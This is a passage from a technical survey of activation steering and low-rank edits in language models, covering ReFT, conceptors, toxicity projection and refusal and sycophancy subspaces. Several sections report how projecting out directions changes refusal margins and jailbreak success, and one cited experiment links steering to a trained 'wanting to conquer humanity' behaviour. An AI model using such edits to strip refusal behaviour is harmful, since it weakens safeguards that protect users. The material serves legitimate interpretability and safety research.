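The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. With the same number of directions, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference in means across the same four layers, and it scored higher at each layer. This is strong evidence that averaging often misses a better single direction.

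Part of the gain may come from keeping unrelated content out of the direction. The texts with a concept were responses to instructions from one genre, such as code, while the texts without it were responses to instructions from all genres. A difference in means would include that contrast in genre, but the training loss does little to push w towards it. This would fit the planted-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, where filtering out the topic greatly improved a difference in means.

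A vector trained on the language-modelling loss alone scored much lower, at 0.026. That comparison may be unfair, because Wu and colleagues did not fix this vector's length as they did for the others. They also didn't search over layers, so even the ReFT-r1 scores may understate what one direction can do.

### Steering as a rank-one weight update

Fine-tuning can sometimes amount to steering along one direction. Suppose part of a model computes Wh + b. Adding αv to its output gives Wh + (b + αv), so, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, constant steering is exactly a change to the bias b. A rank-one change to the weights gives

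(W + vcᵀ)h + b = Wh + b + (cᵀh)v.

This also moves every output along v, but by an amount that depends on the input. It matches constant steering only if cᵀh is the same for all the relevant activations. In the four-text example, the third coordinate is always 1, so c = (0, 0, α) would reproduce the steering edit exactly. Projecting out v is also a rank-one edit, with c = −v if W is the identity and b is zero.

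LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix W. The added matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets each of these as a steering direction v with its own detector c.

A rank-one weight update may not be equivalent to a single steering vector, depending on which weights it changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyses a simplified form of attention in which rank-one updates to the value or output matrices shift all activations along one fixed direction, whatever the data. These matrices determine what attention writes into the residual stream. Rank-one updates to the query or key matrices change which tokens the model attends to, so the direction of the shift depends on the context.

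For MLPs, the match is usually only approximate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, consider an MLP that computes

W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h),

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. A small shift Δh in the input has the same first-order effect as small weight changes ΔW_g and ΔW_u if W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h. The errors grow with the square of the changes. Updating W_d adds a further term, (ΔW_d)m, which steering before the MLP leaves out but steering after it can supply.

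Adila and colleagues found that trained edits at the end of each block came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But these edits vary with the activation and can use several directions, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector can replace fine-tuning.

The connection can also be used to derive steering vectors from a fine-tuned model. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes how a layer's output starts to change as a LoRA adapter is gradually switched on. Because this change depends on the input, the method averages it over many activations, which gives the constant vector with the smallest squared error. The first-order approximation is accurate when second-order effects are small. The averaging also requires directional agreement, since changes that point in different directions for different inputs will largely cancel.

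An edit that keeps one direction but varies its strength falls between adding a constant vector and updating the weights. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains such edits to imitate the effect of a prompt, estimating the strength for each token from that token's activation. These edits outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench. Prompting still did better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow more complex instructions, and the paper attributes this to the limits of one-direction edits.

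## What editing more directions gains and costs

Even when removing one direction is enough to change a behaviour, removing more might change it more completely. But removing each extra direction also removes anything else that varies along it, such as topic or grammar. The label covariance roughly measures how much more the behaviour changes, and the activations' own covariance roughly measures how much other information is lost.

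### The gain and cost of each direction

Suppose we project out k orthonormal directions, the columns of U. This subtracts UUᵀh from each activation h. If the activations have mean zero and covariance Σ, the average squared length of the subtracted part is

tr(UᵀΣU) = q₁ + … + qₖ,

where qᵢ is the variance of the activations along direction i. If the mean μ is not zero, the cost rises by ‖Uᵀμ‖², unless the edit subtracts only UUᵀ(h − μ).

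The gain from editing k directions is easiest to state when they are the leading left singular vectors of the label covariance. Projecting them out removes σ₁² + … + σₖ² from that matrix's squared Frobenius norm, where σᵢ is its i-th largest singular value.

Four equally common classes of behaviour allow three nonzero singular values. In a hypothetical example, these are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the activations have variances of 5, 20 and 40 along the three directions, out of a total variance of 500.

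| Directions removed | Label covariance removed | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64/69 = 93% | 5/500 = 1% |
| 2 | 68/69 = 99% | 25/500 = 5% |
| 3 | 69/69 = 100% | 65/500 = 13% |

The second and third directions carry only the last 7% of the covariance, but they add twelve times as much variance to the edit as the first direction, which carries 93%. With four equal classes, the variance of the class means along direction i is 4σᵢ², which gives 2.56, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three directions. Differences between the classes therefore make up 51% of the variance along the first direction, but less than 1% along each of the other two. Of the 60 units of variance that the second and third directions add to the edit, 59.8 do not come from differences between the class means.

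### When a steep spectrum justifies a small edit

The example favours a small edit because the weak directions carry a lot of unrelated variance, which the singular values don't measure. If the singular values stayed the same but the variances were 5, 0.2 and 0.05, removing all three directions would change the activations by 1.05%, compared with 1% for removing only the first. Leaving the last two out of the edit would then be a mistake, because differences between the classes make up 80% of the variance along each of them, and a classifier could still use them to tell some of the classes apart. The ratio σᵢ²/qᵢ is therefore a better guide to whether a direction is worth removing than σᵢ alone.

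A steep spectrum can also make a rare behaviour easy to miss. The length of a class's column in the label covariance is the distance of the class's mean from the overall mean, multiplied by the class's share of the texts. If two classes are equally far from the overall mean but one is ten times as common, the more common class's column has 100 times the squared length. An engineer who keeps enough directions to cover 93% of the covariance could miss a dangerous behaviour that appears in 1% of the texts.

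The measure of damage is imperfect because a 1% change along a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a 13% change along directions they ignore. It also applies only to projection, since adding αv, where v is a unit vector, changes every activation by a vector of squared length α², regardless of how much the activations vary along v.

### Graded weights

A hard cut-off removes the kth direction completely and leaves the next one untouched. A graded edit removes a fraction γᵢ of the component along each direction i. This leaves (1 − γᵢ)² of the squared covariance along that direction and costs γᵢ²qᵢ, where qᵢ is the cost of removing the whole component. Removing half of a component therefore eliminates three quarters of the squared covariance at a quarter of the full cost.

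To find the best compromise, we can minimise the remaining covariance plus λ times the cost, where λ sets how much the cost matters. The solution is

γᵢ = σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λqᵢ),

which again depends on the ratio of σᵢ² to qᵢ.

Conceptors are a well-known kind of graded edit. Herbert Jaeger introduced them for recurrent networks in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014), and Postmus and Abreu applied them to language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024). A conceptor starts from R, the average of hhᵀ over a set of texts, and gives each eigenvector of R the weight

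γⱼ = λⱼ/(λⱼ + 1/a²),

where λⱼ is the eigenvalue and a is a setting called the aperture. A wide aperture brings all the weights close to 1. Multiplying an activation by the conceptor keeps the directions with large weights. To remove them instead, one can subtract the conceptor from the identity matrix, as *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018) did for sentence vectors.

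The weights depend on how much the activations vary along a direction, not on how well it separates the classes. In the first example, suppose the three directions are also principal components and the mean is zero. With 1/a² = 20, the direction that best separates the classes gets the smallest of the three weights:

| Edit | Weights | Label covariance removed | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
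| One direction | 1, 0, 0 | 93% | 1.0% |
| Two directions | 1, 1, 0 | 99% | 5.0% |
| Graded by σᵢ² | 0.94, 0.50, 0.20 | 97% | 2.2% |
| Graded by σᵢ²/qᵢ | 0.93, 0.17, 0.02 | 94% | 1.0% |
| Conceptor of the activations | 0.20, 0.50, 0.67 | 39% | at least 4.6% |

A conceptor works better if it is built from vectors that vary mainly with the behaviour, such as contrast vectors or class means.

Graded edits can weaken a behaviour's influence on later layers, but they don't hide information. Halving a component halves both the distance between the classes and the spread within them, so a new classifier can separate the classes as well as before.

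Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the main recent test in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. They built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depressive language, each from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. They steered two Gemma 2 models either by replacing the activation with a multiple of its conceptor-filtered version or by blending the original and filtered activations. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor made the 2B model's text score higher on sentiment than the unedited text 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the better of two methods that add a vector. For the 9B model, the figures were 72% and 61%. The conceptor's advantage was 2 to 9 percentage points for the other two concepts.

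One of the added vectors was the average activation over all the sentences, and the other was that average minus the average for random sentences. Unlike the usual difference in means, both mix positive and negative sentences, so most of the difference between the two kinds of sentence cancels out. The comparison also lacks a hard cut-off, which would be needed to show that the graded weights help.

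In the geometric analysis, the weights were barely graded. At an aperture of 10, they added up to between 196 and 199 in the Gemma models, out of a maximum of 200 set by the number of sentences. The average weight was at least 0.98, so the conceptor was close to a hard projection onto the space the sentences span. The steering experiments also tried other apertures.

Conceptors reportedly produce less broken text, but this depends on the version. Blending gave overlong, usually repetitive output in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% and 58% for the two added vectors. Full replacement steered more strongly but gave such output in 38% of configurations.

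### Learned low-rank edits

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns both the directions and the edit from examples of the desired output, so it doesn't need a spectrum. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R now has r orthonormal rows and W and b are also learned. The term Rh gives the activation's current components along the r directions, and Wh + b gives the values that replace them. The formula includes several familiar edits:

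- If W and b are zero, it projects out the r directions.
- If W = R, it adds the constant vector Rᵀb.
- With r = 1 and suitable W and b, it reproduces LEACE for a yes/no label.

A learned edit of rank r can use r directions without deleting everything along them, so its side effects are hard to predict from r. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), earlier work found that a rank of four or more is often enough. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a rank-four edit has about 33,000 parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a steering vector and its strength.

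A low-rank edit can still change other behaviours. *RefusalGuard* (2026) notes that the formula doesn't prevent training from moving activations along the directions that control refusal, and therefore adds a constraint to prevent this.

### Removing toxicity from model weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, removed toxic language by projecting directions out of a model's weights. Their method, ProFS, needs matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and repeats these steps at each chosen layer:

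1. Subtract the non-toxic activation in each pair from the toxic one.
2. Compute the mean non-toxic activation, and project its direction out of every contrast vector.
3. Take the singular value decomposition and keep the k leading directions.
4. Project those directions out of the weight matrix that produces the MLP's output.

Step 2 protects a direction that the model needs for common words and punctuation. Unlike ordinary centring, it doesn't subtract the average contrast vector, so the shift that the pairs share stays in the matrix unless it lies along the protected direction. The edit changes only the MLPs, so the attention blocks can still write along the removed directions.

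Most of their experiments used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, with k = 2. At one layer, the tokens closest to the first two directions were swear words and insults, while those closest to the third and fourth concerned topics such as politics. The results depended heavily on which layers they edited:

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
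| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| 15–24, without step 2 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

Editing all 24 layers removed more than twice as many directions in total as editing the last ten, but it didn't reduce toxicity and did much more damage. The last row has the lowest toxicity because the model mostly wrote nonsense. Skipping step 2 includes the direction of the mean in the edit. The derivation above shows why this is so harmful, since the damage includes the term ‖Uᵀμ‖², which is largest along the mean. The damage from a single badly chosen direction can therefore outweigh the benefit of all the others.

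Uppaal and colleagues used cross-validation to choose k, the number of directions to remove at each of the upper layers, and settled on ten for four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Removing these directions changed the average score on seven tests of general ability by less than 0.7 points. They had first estimated k from the singular values with ScreeNot, a statistical method for separating signal from noise. Those estimates were mostly two or three, far below the ten used in the larger models. They note that ScreeNot optimises the approximation to the data rather than the removal of toxicity.

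A change that reduces toxicity along one leading direction could increase it along another. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) decomposed 128 vectors that a model's MLPs use to write toxic content, and found that most of them pointed towards toxicity along some of the three leading directions and away from it along others.

### More comparisons of rank

In several studies of other tasks, the gains from adding directions often level off early. *SCALPEL* (2026) trained low-rank weight edits to remove one ability at a time, such as translation or moral reasoning. Rank-one edits removed some abilities most strongly but were inconsistent, while rank-two edits worked on all five tasks with little rise in perplexity. Because these edits change weights, the result doesn't mean that each ability occupies two directions in the activations.

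*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) built a subspace from many kinds of harm. Removing the whole subspace only slightly reduced how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded, and removing just its leading direction had about the same effect. Removing too few of the subspace's directions therefore probably doesn't explain the weak effect. Steering along the leading direction reduced jailbreak success much more.

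An intermediate number of directions may work best when the aim is to keep an ability rather than remove it. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) projected a small model's internal vectors onto directions linked to correct answers. The leading directions helped most, but even those with the lowest singular values gave a small improvement. The paper suggests that keeping too few directions loses useful information and keeping too many adds noise.

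Editing many directions damages performance even when the directions are random. On average, k random directions in a d-dimensional space hold k/d of the variance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 random directions from a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a third of the space. This reduced performance by 42% on a bracket-matching task but by 2% on judging whether a count was odd or even. Removing directions chosen by classifiers reduced performance on the two tasks by 92% and 71%, respectively. The damage from removing a given number of directions therefore depends strongly on the task used to measure it.

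*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one random direction from all 80 layers of a large model. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers but not the behaviour under study, so a change in wording is weak evidence that an edit has affected anything important.

An apparent gain can also be a side effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) projected out either one or ten directions that represent the language of a text. The models usually solved more maths problems when the edit also made them stop answering in the requested language. New classifiers could still identify the original language after the edit, so removing even ten directions did not erase all information about it.

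### Rank-two subspaces for refusal and sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues did the most detailed study of side effects, removing two directions at a time. They used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate 100 requests for each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy. To make the pairs for the contrast vectors, they wrote each request once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly.

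They then projected each category's subspace out of the activations for new requests given with a neutral instruction, and measured the decision margin, log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY). A fall of 4 in this margin divides the odds of refusing by about 55. The table gives average absolute changes in the margin over the last 12 layers, with one layer edited at a time.

| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace | Ratio of first to third |
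|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 |

The side effects were 91–96% as large as the intended effects, so the edits were hardly specific to a category. The result covers only categories of refusal, which might be expected to share a mechanism, so it doesn't show that editing refusal changes sycophancy. The measure also covers only the model's choice between two words, not the text it would write.

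The large ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions account for about 0.05% of the variance, while the leading principal components of contrast vectors probably account for far more. If a learned subspace accounted for 5%, editing it would produce a change with 100 times the squared size of the random edit, even if the subspace had nothing to do with refusal. Random subspaces with the same variance as the learned one would be a fairer control. The ratio also varied widely across layers, from 11 to 366 in Mistral.

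Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with existing jailbreak prompts and with sycophancy in five subject areas. In Llama-3-8B, removing the subspace for sycophancy about maths lowered the sycophancy margin by 6.3 for maths and by 5.7 to 7.3 for the other subjects. In three larger models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, removing the subspace for one refusal category also affected the others.

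They tested the number of directions in Gemma-2-9B at a single layer:

| Directions removed | Same category | Other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Editing a third direction made the side effects one-third larger without strengthening the intended effect. Sharma and colleagues chose two directions as a compromise, but editing only one was the most selective. Their test also put the one-direction edit at a disadvantage because they centred the contrast vectors. Centring removes the difference in means, which other studies found to be the most useful single direction for controlling refusal.

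Weaker edits were no more selective. In Gemma, removing half of the component along both directions for deceptive requests changed the margin by 0.76 on deceptive requests and by up to 1.08 on other categories. Removing all of it changed the margin by 3.26 and up to 3.33, respectively.

### Why overlap did not predict the damage

Removing one category's subspace can affect another category, but in three models Sharma and colleagues found that the overlap between the two subspaces accounted for at most 18% of the variation in the size of this side effect. The correlation between overlap and side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, after removing two directions associated with the overall decision.

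In Gemma, removing the against-policy subspace lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.21. Overlap between the two subspaces cannot explain this difference, because the overlap is the same whichever subspace is removed.

A first-order calculation shows what matters instead. Let g be the gradient of the margin and let b₁ and b₂ be the directions removed. The margin changes by about

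−(gᵀb₁)(b₁ᵀh) − (gᵀb₂)(b₂ᵀh).

Each term multiplies the model's sensitivity along a direction by the activation's component along it. Neither factor is the overlap between two subspaces.

For example, suppose the margin is 1.6 times the first coordinate minus 1.2 times the second, and the activation is (4, 3). One category's direction is (1, 0) and the other's is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.36 in either order. Projecting out (1, 0) lowers the margin from 2.8 to −3.6. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) leaves it at 2.8, because moving along that direction doesn't change the margin.

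Sharma and colleagues propose that the missing factor is how closely a subspace aligns with the decision directions, which they choose by correlation with the margin. Their results only partly support this. The table compares each subspace's smallest angle to the decision subspace with its effect on the same category, eight layers from the output.

| Category | Gemma angle | Gemma effect | Mistral angle | Mistral effect |
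|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 57° | −0.47 | 73° | −0.15 |
| Copyright | 37° | +3.84 | 72° | −1.48 |
| Deceptive | 75° | −7.86 | 35° | −0.57 |
| Sexual | 80° | +0.98 | 56° | −17.27 |
| Against policy | 49° | −8.17 | 65° | −16.20 |

In Mistral, the subspace closest to the decision directions had the second-smallest effect. In Gemma, one of the two largest effects came from a subspace nearly perpendicular to them. For the larger models, the paper's appendix associates larger angles with stronger effects, which contradicts the main text. The calculation above requires the directions that change the decision, but correlation with the margin only shows which directions predict it.

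The activation's component along the removed directions probably matters too. In Mistral, removing the against-policy subspace lowered the margin by 14.7 to 16.2 in all five categories, while removing the harmful subspace lowered it by at most 0.35. The drop depended almost entirely on the subspace rather than the request. The test prompts all share the same instruction and closing question, so their activations may have nearly the same components along the removed directions. The projection doesn't subtract the mean first, so it deletes this shared part too. Subtracting only UUᵀ(h − μ) from h would show how much of the damage comes from removing the mean's component.

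The attempt to separate shared directions from private ones supports the same conclusion. For deceptive and sexual requests in Llama, Sharma and colleagues removed only the part of one category's subspace that the other's did not share. Removing this private part from one of the two subspaces raised the margins for the two categories by 2.67 and 2.64. A direction can therefore be private to one category's contrast vectors and still affect both categories almost equally.

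### Side effects between different behaviours

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested side effects between less closely related behaviours. They steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to change harmful answers, bias or hallucination, and measured ten other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgement and political views. Some combinations of method, model and target behaviour had severe side effects, and no factor alone determined the result. An edit that is safe in one model therefore needs to be tested again in another.

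Some side effects arise because two behaviours are hard to separate, even in principle. Users want a model to keep its answer when they raise unsupported objections but to change it when they offer good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model yield less to unsupported objections can also make it yield less to good evidence.

Steering several behaviours at once can also make each edit weaker or stronger than intended if their directions are not orthogonal. If two vectors of length one have cosine similarity ρ, their sum has a component of 1 + ρ along each. *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. Adding the first pair would move the activations only 55% of the intended distance along each direction, and adding the second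 pair would move them 146%.

Similar directions don't always cause large side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

### Making two directions perpendicular

A common remedy is to remove from one steering vector v its component along the direction w of another behaviour:

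v′ = v − (wᵀv)w, where w has length one.

Adding v′, which is v with its component along w removed, doesn't immediately change the activation's component along w. This prevents the side effect only if w is also the direction that controls the second behaviour. Suppose w = (0, 1) but the score for the second behaviour is the sum of both coordinates. Adding v = (0.8, 0.6) raises that score by 1.4. Adding v′ = (0.8, 0) raises it by 0.8, or by 1 if we scale v′ back to length one. To avoid the side effect to first order, v′ would have to be perpendicular to the gradient of the second behaviour's score, and that gradient can vary from prompt to prompt.

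The texts may also make a clean separation impossible. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that perpendicular vectors made steering several traits more robust but did not eliminate interference. Its data contained almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic, so there was little evidence of what warmth alone looks like.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test in *Behavioral Couplings* because they created the link between behaviours themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. For example, one character explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model showed neither behaviour in any pair by default. The researchers then steered the model towards the first behaviour in each pair and measured the second,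 before and after removing the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector.

| Steered towards | Second behaviour | Highest rate, original vector | Highest rate, perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

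Steering still produced the first behaviour in up to 100% of answers. The original vectors did not produce the second behaviour in a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the training created the link between the two behaviours. Making the vectors perpendicular at the edited layer hardly weakened this link, probably because later layers still connect the behaviours.

These rates are the highest found across many layers and strengths. The second behaviour appeared only within limited ranges of both, so an engineer might find a setting that avoids it, but would have to know which behaviour to test for. The rates were also probably measured on ten questions per behaviour, so differences of ten points mean little.
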